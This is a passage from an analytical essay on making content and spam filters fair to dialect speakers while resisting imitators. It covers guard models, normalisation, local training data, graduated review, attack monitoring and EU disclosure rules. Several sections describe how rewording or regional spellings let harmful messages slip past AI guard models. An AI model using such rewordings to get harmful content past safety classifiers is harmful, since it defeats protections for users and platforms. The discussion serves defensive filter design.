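Normalisation means converting a message to a standard form before the filter scores it. The simplest kind works on characters, turning look-alike letters back into ordinary ones, deleting invisible characters and closing gaps inside words. In Rusert and colleagues' experiments, converting the look-alikes back removed most of the effect of the attack that used them.

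This does almost no harm to AAE speakers, because AAE spellings use ordinary letters. It could do more harm to people who mix scripts. The Russian word for "mouth", typed in capitals, looks like the English word "POT", so a program that treats every Cyrillic letter as a disguised Latin one could misclassify a remark about the dentist as one about drugs.

Correcting spelling before scoring is riskier still. If a program changes "talkin" to "talking", a real speaker avoids the penalty and an imitator gains nothing by adding the word, much as if the filter had subtracted exactly what the marker adds to the score. But a program that isn't designed to handle the dialect may "correct" the habitual "be" in "she be singing" and change what the sentence means. It may also replace a dialect word it doesn't recognise with the closest standard word, which could turn a greeting into an insult or a threat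 into nonsense.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives an example from Taiwan, where many people mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. Writers often spell Hokkien words with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. A vulgar term for sex written this way got past a widely used moderation model. A normaliser that treated the characters as typing errors would probably miss the meaning too, because it would not account for the spelling convention.

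Kim and colleagues cite TADA, a 2023 method that does something similar inside a language model. It adjusts the model's internal representation of non-standard English to match that of standard English. The text stays unchanged, but distinctions that only the dialect makes could still be lost because standard English is the target.

An operator can score both the original message and the normalised version, but must then decide which score to act on. The higher score catches disguised messages but keeps the dialect penalty. Acting on the lower one helps dialect speakers, but it also lets through any harmful message that the normaliser accidentally makes look milder, and an attacker can search for such messages. A sensible compromise is to normalise characters in everyone's messages and show a dialect translation only to human reviewers, alongside the original.

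Some filters tolerate odd spelling without a normaliser. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation model built for the languages of Singapore. Its developers made five noisy copies of each test message in Singlish, the local colloquial English, by randomly changing capitals, punctuation and spelling. The model's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while that of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The score of an earlier version of LionGuard rose from 58.4 to 64.2, but it may not have understood the noisy messages any better, because a filter that misses a lot of harm can raise its F1 by flagging more of everything. Random typos are also a weaker test than spellings chosen by an attacker, and they provide little evidence of how a filter handles dialect.

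### Same meaning, same verdict

An operator can also train the filter to classify a message the same way however someone words it. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried this with guard models, which screen text for safety, usually in conversations with chatbots. They varied the wording of the chatbots' responses but did not vary the users' dialect.

Guard models can be sensitive to wording. On a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), one model scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41.

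For each response, Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model write paraphrases and discard any that it judged to have changed the meaning. The guard model scored each remaining version, giving scores p₁ to pₙ. They then chose one target score, p̂, for the whole set and trained the guard model to reduce its average distance from that target:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{p}|$$

This method needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters. With the average score as the target, the models changed their verdicts less often, partly because they had started to rate nearly everything as safe. Their accuracy on a separate test with human labels fell.

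Their own rule sets the target based on how the scores are spread. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th. Applied to dialect, a rule like this could pull the score of a harmful message's one successful disguise back towards "unsafe", and the score of a harmless message's one unfairly flagged wording towards "safe".

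Across six guard models, the training reduced the variation between paraphrases by about 58%. Accuracy rose by about 2.5% on average, though some models started low. The larger version of ShieldGemma went from 47.7% to 49.1% on a test with only two possible answers.

The results most relevant to dialect are those for Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate English, styles that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the share of responses for which the model reversed its verdict on at least one restyled version. It covers only responses that the model had confidently judged unsafe or safe in their original wording.

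| Guard model | Unsafe, before training | Unsafe, after | Safe, before training | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, larger | 58.3% | 37.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller | 84.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian, larger | 20.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian, smaller | 27.3% | 16.7% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, larger | 42.3% | 18.2% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
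| ShieldGemma, smaller | 54.5% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

With all six models, the training made it harder for an imitator to get an unsafe message through by writing it in a new style. With three of the six, however, it also made a dialect speaker's safe message less likely to still be classified as safe. So the training improved resistance more reliably than fairness, at least for these invented styles.

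In one example, the larger Llama Guard gave a safety score of 0.26 to a statement that people with mental disabilities should be kept apart from society, but 0.94 to a paraphrase written as a mock-Shakespearean question. After training, the scores fell to 0.09 and 0.41, so the model flagged both versions.

The percentages for unsafe responses probably come from small samples, since many match simple fractions such as 7/12 and 6/11. The categories also depend on each model's own first verdict, which may have been wrong. Pinneri and Louizos say their method addresses natural variation rather than deliberate attacks. Unlike certified robustness, it offers no guarantee, and an attacker can keep looking for a wording that the training didn't cover.

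To use the method for dialect, an operator would need sets of messages that mean the same thing in both varieties. The small language model may not be reliable at checking this. In a comparison with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' standard for similarity, although accepting only its most confident answers raised this figure. A model that handles AAE poorly might also reject good translations and accept bad ones. AAE speakers would therefore have to write or check the pairs, which would make the method more expensive but no less useful.

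As with training that hides dialect, success would mean that dialect markers made no difference to the verdict, for speakers or for imitators.

### Training on local language

TWGuard is Llama Guard 3 with further training on messages from Taiwan. Chu and colleagues took the messages from two public collections, one of conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and the other of posts from the gossip section of PTT, a large discussion board. They scored the messages with Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service and selected 2,939, and at least two annotators labeled each one. To get more harmful examples, they had a language model without safety training turn borderline harmless messages into harmful ones, and annotators kept 633 of these.

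The final training set had 16,267 messages, about 7% of them harmful. The test set had 532 harmless and 133 harmful messages from the same collections. Chu and colleagues also trained two versions on much smaller sets with about equal numbers of harmless and harmful messages. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

| Model | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages missed |
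|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 (2.6%) | 58 (43.6%) |
| TWGuard | 1 (0.2%) | 8 (6.0%) |
| Trained on 2,336 messages | 5 (0.9%) | 5 (3.8%) |
| Trained on 1,078 messages | 9 (1.7%) | 3 (2.3%) |

Both kinds of error fell because the model got better at telling harmless messages from harmful ones. Changing the threshold alone cannot reduce both. Around a thousand local examples were enough for most of the improvement.

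Bigger and more general models did worse on this test. Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, flagged 21 harmless messages, 18 of them about politics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest false positive rate, 7.0%, but it used Llama Guard's general policy instead of one written for Taiwan, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have worked with a tailored policy.

The test may also overstate TWGuard's performance. According to Chu and colleagues, the harmless examples came from messages that scored low for toxicity in the first screening. If so, the test contained few harmless messages that look offensive, the kind that matters most to dialect speakers. Chu and colleagues had no independent dataset of Taiwanese messages on which to check the model.

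About 69% of the harmful messages that Llama Guard missed used a rhetorical question form typical of the gossip board. TWGuard may have learned to recognise hostility behind such questions. It may also have learned to treat the form itself as a sign of harm, since 621 of the 669 harmful messages that annotators found came from that board. In that case it would penalise a harmless local habit, as older filters penalised AAE. Chu and colleagues don't report how many harmless test messages used the form, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

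An imitator has no obvious way to exploit a filter like this, unless the filter has learned to treat some local slang as a sign of harmlessness. The filter also leaves a smaller coverage gap for outsiders to exploit by switching to the local variety. For speakers, the main drawbacks are the labelling work and the risk of new penalties for styles that happen to be common in the harmful examples.

### Evidence outside the text

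Spammers can easily add dialect markers to a message, but a good sending record takes time to build. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues*, a help page for bulk senders, lists many signals unrelated to wording. Google tells senders to authenticate their mail, which confirms the domain it came from, and to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1%. It also recommends sending at a steady rate and raising the volume slowly. A filter can also check where a message's links lead.

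Google describes daily volume increases of 25% to 100% as common for senders recovering from delivery delays. At those rates, growing from 100 messages a day to 100,000 takes between 10 and 31 days. A spammer who loses a domain after every campaign has to repeat this buildup, however convincing the dialect. Spammers can avoid it by hijacking an account with a good record, and authentication doesn't prevent that because it confirms the domain, not the sender's honesty.

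These rules also burden honest newcomers. If a community group sends a newsletter to 500 people and one of them reports it, its spam rate for that mailing is 0.2%, twice Google's recommended limit. Google warns that senders who share an address or domain can damage one another's reputation, so a small organisation on a cheap shared service may lose reputation because of other customers' mail.

Scoring only behaviour can shift wrongful flags from dialect speakers to new senders. Suppose, in a version of the worked example, that a mail filter ignores wording, established honest senders average 0 for behaviour, spammers average 4, and the filter flags anything above 2. It then flags 2.3% of established senders' mail in every dialect and misses 2.3% of spam. But if new honest senders average 1, it flags 15.9% of their mail, the same rate at which the original filter flagged harmless dialect.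 Unlike dialect speakers under the original filter, new senders face this higher rate only until they become established.

Wikipedia has long faced this problem with new contributors. Its volunteers can see whether an editor has an account and a profile page, and tend to be more suspicious of those who have neither. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied what happened on 23 language editions when volunteers could also see flags from a program that predicts whether an edit is damaging. They compared edits that scored just above the program's thresholds with edits just below. The two groups were almost the same in quality, so a sudden jump in how often volunteers undid edits was probably due to the flag.

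Volunteers undid flagged edits more often, and the effect was largest for established editors, whose mistakes had previously attracted less attention. Other people were also less likely to reverse the volunteers' decisions on flagged edits. A score based on content can therefore correct some of the unfairness of judging people by their accounts.

But the prediction program had a bias of its own against editors without accounts. They made 45% of the edits near its lowest threshold and 94% of those near its highest. Some of that difference may reflect edits that really were damaging. TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe the effect on fairness as complex and dependent on circumstances.

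TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that disgruntled users can coordinate their reports to overwhelm moderators or target opposing views. Readers who mistake a dialect for abuse may also report it in good faith. An operator should therefore give more weight to reports from people who chose to receive a sender's messages than to reports from other recipients.

### What a stricter filter costs honest people

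The penalty on newcomers is part of a general problem. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, argue that defences against gaming often protect an institution at the expense of honest people. They define the social burden of a classifier f as

$$B_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' : f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\middle|\; y=1\right]$$

Here y = 1 means a person deserves to pass, f(x′) = 1 means the classifier passes someone with features x′, and c is the cost of changing features from x to x′. For a filter, the burden is the average effort a writer needs to get a harmless message through.

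In Milli and colleagues' model, the institution passes everyone whose estimated chance of being deserving exceeds a threshold. The most accurate threshold is 0.5 without gaming and at least that high with gaming. They prove that, under gaming, any threshold more accurate than 0.5 also increases the social burden. They recommend choosing a point between the two extremes that suits the case, instead of automatically taking the most accurate one.

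Milli and colleagues then prove that a stricter threshold widens the gap between groups in two situations. In the first, the available evidence makes deserving members of one group look less deserving than those of the other. Their example, which is close to dialect, is grammatical errors in a job application. The errors may suggest carelessness, but they have another explanation when the applicant is a non-native speaker, so qualified non-native speakers get lower estimates than equally qualified native speakers. In the second, the groups look the same but every change takes one group κ times as much effort, and the gap equals κ − 1 times the other group's burden.

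The worked example illustrates the first situation if we assume that the effort of rewriting a message equals the number of points its writer must take off the score, and that the operator responds to attackers by lowering the harm threshold for everybody.

| Harm threshold | Average effort, harmless standard | Average effort, harmless dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
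| 1.5 | 0.029 | 0.198 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.399 | 0.316 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 makes the gap about four times as large. The gap grows further if dialect speakers also find it harder to rewrite a message in standard English.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so raising the score needed for a loan increased the burden on Black borrowers more. The scores and repayments were real data, but the researchers made assumptions about how hard it is to improve a score. The pattern held under every assumption they tried.

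Helping the disadvantaged group to adapt may not solve the problem. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* summarises a companion paper, *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), which found that subsidising that group's efforts to adapt can leave everybody worse off. For a filter, the subsidy might be a free tool that rewrites dialect in standard English. If the operator then tightened the filter because rewriting had become easy, people who didn't use the tool would be worse off.

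Later work offers ways to soften the trade-off. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a penalty for social burden to the training objective, so the operator can choose how much accuracy to give up to reduce that burden. In a two-group example in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), a decision-maker reduces both unfairness and manipulation, with little loss of utility, by changing the weights on its objectives. This result depends on particular conditions that a filter may not meet.

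Milli and colleagues' theorems also apply only to moving a threshold while the evidence stays the same. A filter that understands the dialect better can reduce both wrongful flags and misses, as TWGuard did on its own test, which is a good reason to improve the evidence before making the threshold stricter. But new evidence can also be a burden to collect, and Milli and colleagues suggest dropping a requirement that burdens people heavily and adds little accuracy. Making every commenter verify a phone number might be an example.

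### Native speakers and graduated action

An operator can also leave difficult decisions to reviewers who know the dialect. They should judge whether the message is harmful, not whether the writer is a real speaker. Machine-written AAE can pass as genuine, so reviewers who try to identify impostors will probably miss many and accuse some genuine speakers. If they judge harm instead, an imitator gains nothing by convincing them that the dialect is real, since that doesn't make a threat less harmful.

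Native speakers can also help test the filter. *LionGuard 2* reports 391 test cases curated with native annotators. The model beat its closest competitor by 8.3% in Malay and 2.4% in Chinese, but was only moderately good in Tamil, a weakness that a single combined score could have hidden. Language models that follow a written policy need such checks too. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, acknowledges that these models' performance in multiple languages remains hard to confirm. He co-founded a company that develops such systems, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

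Review works best together with graduated action, in which the allowance changes the sanction but never exempts a message from the rules. In the worked example, the filter could allow anything that scores below 2 and remove anything above 3, whatever its dialect. If a message scores between 2 and 3 and appears to be in dialect, the filter would hold it for a reviewer without adding a strike to the account. If the reviewer then found the message harmful, the writer would get the normal strike, because without it an imitator could keep trying at no risk.

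A limited search found no study of graduated sanctions for comments, but other systems use the idea. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* shows that Gmail slows down bulk mail that fails certain authentication checks, which gives honest senders a chance to fix a faulty setup. On Wikipedia, one program automatically removes clear vandalism, while people decide less certain cases using the flags that TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied. Volunteers undid about 13% of edits near the "maybe damaging" threshold, 45% near "likely damaging" and 85% near "very likely damaging". The flags caused some of those decisions, but such large differences suggest that a program's scores can help separate cases that need different treatment.

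### Choosing for bulk mail and for comments

Bulk-mail filters and comment filters can both normalise disguised characters and benefit from training on local language, but they need different ways to handle the remaining uncertainty.

For bulk mail, the operator should rely mainly on the sender's behaviour. Bulk senders have domains, sending histories and recipients who can complain, and it is reasonable to ask a business to increase its volume gradually over a few weeks. The operator usually can't ask strangers to read private mail, so native-speaker review is mostly unavailable. Missing a scam can also do serious harm, which makes it hard to justify any leniency that an imitator could claim.

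The operator can still reduce the dialect penalty by limiting how much spelling can raise the score, whoever the sender is. For instance, if the filter counts several dialect spellings as one piece of evidence, three of them raise the chance of spam in the first section's example to 67% instead of 99%. Spammers gain nothing by adding these spellings, because the spellings never lower the score. For new senders, the filter should slow delivery instead of sending everything to the spam folder. The delay still burdens them, but only temporarily.

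A user's behaviour is less informative with comments, because the harm is usually in the words and a person with a long, blameless history can still post a threat. Making new users wait weeks to comment freely would silence many innocent people. But comments are usually public, so reviewers can read them. The operator should therefore train the filter on local language and send dialect messages that it cannot classify confidently to native speakers.

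The table uses the same 100,000 harmless dialect messages, 1,000 harmful ones from real speakers and 2,000 from imitators whose markers add nothing to the score. It assumes that reviewers see every message in these groups that scores between 2 and 3, and misjudge one in ten.

| Design | Harmless dialect messages removed | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2 for everyone | 15,866 | 340 |
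| Threshold of 3 for dialect | 2,275 | 1,159 |
| Native-speaker review between 2 and 3 | 3,634 | 422 |

Compared with a threshold of 2 for everyone, review prevents about 150 wrongful removals for each additional miss, while the higher dialect threshold prevents only 17. However, reviewers have to read about 14,400 messages, which takes 120 hours at 30 seconds each, and harmless speakers have to wait for the review.

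Imitators can make the wait longer even if reviewers catch nearly all of them. Ten times as many imitators would raise the reading time to about 171 hours. An operator who can't pay for that much reading could hold only messages that contain links or possible threats, publish the rest while they await review, and use account history to limit how many messages one sender can have in the queue.

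## Running the filter once attackers respond

Testing before release covers only the imitations the testers thought of. Once a filter with a dialect allowance is running, senders can try others, and everyone's language keeps changing. Four things are worth watching: harm among the messages that received the allowance, sudden growth in particular dialect markers, appeals, and the dialect detector's accuracy. Both imitation and innocent changes can affect all four.

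The numbers below are invented and continue the worked example. The ordinary threshold is 2, the threshold for dialect messages is 3, and the dialect markers that imitators use add nothing to the harm score.

### Harm that the allowance let through

The operator should look most closely at messages that the detector classifies as dialect and that score between 2 and 3, because the filter would have flagged them without the allowance. In the example, this band contains 13,591 harmless messages and 136 harmful ones from real speakers, so about 1% of it is harmful. If attackers send 2,000 messages that imitate the dialect, 683 of them fall in this band and the harmful share rises to 5.7%.

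The 683 extra misses would barely change platform-wide figures. If dialect speakers send 5% of two million harmless messages, those misses are about 0.03% of all messages. A change that small also has several possible causes, as did the changes in Meta's figures after it raised its removal thresholds in 2025.

User reports arrive quickly but are hard to interpret. Suppose readers report 20% of the harmful messages in the band and mistakenly report 0.1% of the harmless ones. If a popular post then brings the dialect to readers who don't know it, the share of harmless messages reported might rise to 1.1%.

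| What happens | Reports | Share that concern harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 41 | 67% |
| Imitators arrive | 177 | 92% |
| Outsiders misread the dialect | 177 | 15% |

The last two cases produce the same number of reports, and so could a coordinated group filing false ones. Only someone who understands the messages can tell which of the three has happened.

Moderators don't always understand the posts they review. Chamisa (2026), writing for Global Voices, describes Bereket Tsegay, who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya, often in languages he didn't speak. He usually left a video up if nothing looked obviously wrong and nobody had reported it, but he took it down if many people had. A moderator who follows that rule treats genuine dialect that has been misread the same way as dialect an attacker is imitating.

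### A marker that suddenly becomes popular

Imitators who find a marker that works will probably reuse it. A rise in a marker's use suggests imitation when it is concentrated in new accounts, in messages with the same links or payment requests, and in messages that score just below the dialect threshold. The strategic model by Ahmadi and colleagues predicts this bunching below the threshold, whereas harmless dialect messages in the example become rarer as scores approach 3.

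A song, a joke or a news event can also make a dialect marker much more common overnight. In that case the growth should appear across many established accounts and subjects, mostly in messages with low scores. Counting accounts as well as messages helps because one bulk sender can produce thousands of messages. Hijacked accounts make this check less reliable.

Chance produces alarms too. If the operator tracks 500 markers and flags any whose daily count is more than three standard deviations above normal, it will get nearly five false alarms a week. That estimate assumes the counts follow a bell curve, but word counts are usually more erratic. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

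### Appeals by variety

With the dialect threshold at 3, the filter wrongly flags 2,275 harmless dialect messages. Suppose writers appeal 10% of those flags and 2% of the blocks on harmful messages from real dialect speakers, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. There will be about 244 appeals, and 93% of them will succeed.

If imitators appeal 10% of their 1,000 blocked messages, the number of appeals rises to 344 and the success rate falls to 66%. An operator could mistake the lower success rate for an improvement, because a smaller share of appeals reveals an error, but the filter still wrongly flags the same 2,275 messages.

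The success rate of appeals also falls if real speakers give up on appealing. The number of appeals then falls too, so the operator should track both figures. A third possible cause is that new reviewers don't know the dialect and reject good appeals. Native speakers can check for this by rereading a sample of the rejections. A rising success rate usually points to over-flagging, though it could mean that imitators have learned what convinces reviewers.

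These measures depend on someone reading the appeals. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* reports the Board's account of a case in which Meta automatically closed a user's report about an AI-generated video, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the video only after the Board got involved. If an operator counted an appeal like this as failed, it would record its own mistake as a correct decision.

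### Slang that spreads beyond its community

A dialect detector becomes less accurate as other people adopt the words it relies on. Suppose 5% of messages are in AAE, and the detector recognises 80% of them but misclassifies 1% of other messages as AAE. About 81% of the messages that get the allowance are then in AAE. If the slang spreads and that error rate rises to 4%, the share falls to 51%.

The share would also fall if many outsiders began imitating the dialect. But slang usually takes months to spread, and most outsiders who use it send harmless messages. Meanwhile, the dialect's speakers may lose the allowance because they have moved on to newer words that the detector doesn't know.

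An allowance can also become too generous as slang spreads, because a retrained filter will penalise a spelling less once it is common in everybody's harmless messages. If the dialect penalty in the example shrinks from 1 to 0.4 and the operator leaves the dialect threshold at 3, the filter will miss 34.5% of real speakers' harmful messages, up from 15.9%. Lowering the dialect threshold to 2.4 would restore the original balance. The operator should therefore recalculate the allowance whenever it retrains the filter.

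Replacing the underlying model can shift the scores overnight. Meta told staff to switch moderation from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

Regularly rerunning a fixed set of messages from known speakers can show whether the filter or its senders have changed. If the scores on that set change, the filter has changed. Senders have probably changed if only the live figures move. The set will slowly become dated, so speakers need to keep contributing new messages.

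### Responding to a suspected attack

Native speakers should first check whether the harm is real. In the example, a random sample of 200 messages from the band between 2 and 3 would normally contain about two harmful ones, and about eleven during the attack. If the operator treats six or more harmful messages as confirmation of an attack, it will raise a false alarm 1.6% of the time and recognise the attack about 97% of the time. One reader, spending 30 seconds on each message, can check the sample in 100 minutes.

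The operator should then act on what the campaign's messages have in common, such as a link, a phone number or a group of accounts. If the messages depend on one dialect marker, the detector can stop counting that marker as evidence of dialect. The marker shouldn't raise the harm score, though, because real speakers still use it.

To compare these responses, suppose 70% of the imitated messages contain a link that no harmless message contains. Suppose also that 90% of the imitated messages, but only 4% of real dialect messages, need one particular marker to get the allowance.

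| Response | Extra harmless dialect messages flagged | Extra imitated messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block the link | 0 | 700 |
| Stop counting the marker as dialect | 544 | 614 |
| Withdraw the allowance | 13,591 | 683 |

Blocking the link stops slightly more of the attack than withdrawing the allowance, without flagging any additional speakers. Ignoring the marker stops almost as much, and flags only a small fraction of the additional speakers that withdrawing the allowance would. Real campaigns will rarely be this simple, and attackers can switch to another link or marker. If a different 4% of dialect messages depends on each marker, ignoring 25 markers amounts to withdrawing the allowance, so each of these measures should expire when the campaign ends.

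Next, the operator should measure false positives again among the messages that the fix affects. Ignoring the marker raises the overall false positive rate for dialect messages only slightly, from 2.3% to 2.8%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for added evasion, detecting that increase takes about 13,000 harmless messages in each arm of the test. Among messages that depend on the marker, however, the rate rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, and about 70 messages in each arm are enough to detect the increase.

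The operator should change the allowance itself only if the attack continues after all this, and can start with the kind of message attackers are abusing. For instance, it could drop the allowance for requests for money and keep it for ordinary conversation, or hold messages in the band for review instead of publishing them.

Withdrawing the allowance completely harms real speakers of the dialect. In the example, the filter would flag 14,410 more messages, and 94% of those would be harmless messages from speakers. The imitators could go back to standard English, in which 15.9% of their messages get through. Full withdrawal would also give anyone who wanted to hurt the community a reason to imitate its dialect, since doing so could provoke the operator into removing the protection.

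### What European law makes an operator disclose

Users need to know a filter's rules to contest them, but publishing a threshold shows imitators what they have to meet. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) recall arguing in 2020 that automated moderation should be highly transparent and easy to appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) made some of those demands law for online services that host users' posts. Recital 14 puts email outside the Act's definition of an online platform, so the duties described here mostly apply to comment filters.

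Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts their posts. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision. The Act's definition of content moderation, in the text published by the Council of the EU, includes demotion as well as removal. A platform in the EU therefore generally can't hide posts without telling their authors, even though hiding them silently would slow down imitators trying to learn the rule. Article 17 exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so the platform doesn't have to explain its decisions to bulk scammers.

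Article 20 on appeals, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives users at least six months to complain. Platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone and must handle each one in a timely, non-discriminatory and non-arbitrary way. A platform whose reviewers routinely misread a dialect could have difficulty showing that it meets this standard.

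The Act also requires regular public reports. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), these must describe any automated moderation, its precise purposes and its safeguards. Providers must also report how accurate their automated systems are (European Commission, 2025). For the largest platforms, Article 42 requires accuracy figures for each official EU language.

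These figures can easily hide a dialect penalty. Wei (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, criticised the term "accuracy" as vague because the Act doesn't specify the test data or who decides the correct answers. If 5% of harmless messages in a language are in a dialect, the filter in the worked example correctly passes 97.0% of all harmless messages without the allowance and 97.7% with it. The platform could report about 97% accuracy in either case, although the allowance cuts the false positive rate for dialect speakers from 15.9% to 2.3%.

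None of these provisions mentions thresholds. A platform would probably have to disclose that it uses automated dialect detection and why, but it probably wouldn't have to publish the number 3. This is an inference from the Act's wording, which a regulator or court could read differently. Under Article 40, regulators can ask the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, so they may learn the threshold even if it isn't public.

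The operator can reasonably publish that the allowance exists and why, the error rates for each variety, and the results of appeals. It can show the exact threshold, the detector's markers and any current countermeasures only to regulators and independent auditors. Hiding the allowance's existence would achieve little, since a bulk sender in the worked example could infer it from about 15 messages.

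Official reports are too slow to reveal an attack in progress because the largest platforms publish theirs twice a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight large platforms' first standardised reports with 630 million statements of reasons in the EU's public database. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at every platform. At X, the median delay between a decision and its arrival in the database was 30.9 days. The database holds details about each decision but not the post itself, so outside researchers can't use it to calculate error rates by dialect.

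### Meta replaces human reviewers

The monitoring described above depends on people who can read the messages, and the largest social media company is cutting back on them. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement and reduce its reliance on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied human moderators. The Decoder reports that language models had already replaced roughly half of human moderation requests, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

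Meta says the new systems can learn regional slang and code words. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

Staff have been less positive. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report from November 2026 in which employees called the change a "mess". They said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Some teams reportedly have half to two thirds of their former staff. These claims are unnamed insiders' accounts rather than measurements.

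Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Meta had given the same two figures earlier in the year, according to The Decoder.

Both sides could be right, because an average can improve while one group's treatment gets much worse. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10% of both standard and dialect messages, and dialect messages make up 5% of the total. If an AI system makes mistakes on 8% of standard messages and 22% of dialect messages, its overall error rate is 8.7%. That is 13% lower than the human rate, even though the error rate on dialect has more than doubled. Meta's figure doesn't show whether this has happened, so separate results for each variety are needed to check.

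Meta's moderation models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the same Financial Times report as The Decoder. If those reviewers misread a dialect, the models may have learned to misread it too. Meta's examples of decisions that people will keep making are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. They don't include appeals over single comments, which would reveal a dialect penalty much sooner.

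The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

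The Oversight Board has since begun its own study. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, it asks the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, and how to test and audit the systems. It also asks about appeals and about languages with little training data. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so its report could draw on evidence that outside researchers lack, although confidentiality may limit how much it can publish.

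The Board has to consider hateful posts that filters miss as well as wrongful removals. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Board that coded language, manipulation across languages, and humour or disclaimers can all make hateful posts look harmless. A model that learns to be lenient towards unfamiliar slang could let more of these posts through.

### Languages with hardly any coverage

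Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The new figure is a share of people, not languages, so it could be correct even if the systems handled few of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Someone who posts in Luo may be counted as covered because they also speak English.

Chamisa cites a 2025 review, *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, which found that only 42 African languages had any meaningful presence in the models it compared. The models handled just four with any consistency: Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. The review covered general language models, so it doesn't give error rates for any platform's filter. TikTok declined to say which African languages its moderation tools cover.

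Messages that mix languages are also a problem. In research with technology designers in six African countries, adding a single Yoruba word to an English prompt led to errors ranging from partial mistranslations to unrelated answers. If a moderation model has the same weakness, one unfamiliar word could cause it to wrongly block or wrongly allow an otherwise English message.

Chamisa describes failures of both kinds. TikTok suspended the account of Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili, then restored it after he appealed. He never learned the reason for either decision. In Ethiopia, false claims that the country's troops had seized an Eritrean port spread widely on Facebook before fact-checkers debunked them. TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second, but these counts can't show how many removals were wrong.

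A dialect allowance can't close these coverage gaps. Hiring people in the region isn't enough either if the platform then sends them videos in languages they don't speak, as Tsegay's experience shows. A platform with no Luo readers can't begin to respond to a suspected attack in Luo, because it has nobody to confirm that the messages are harmful.
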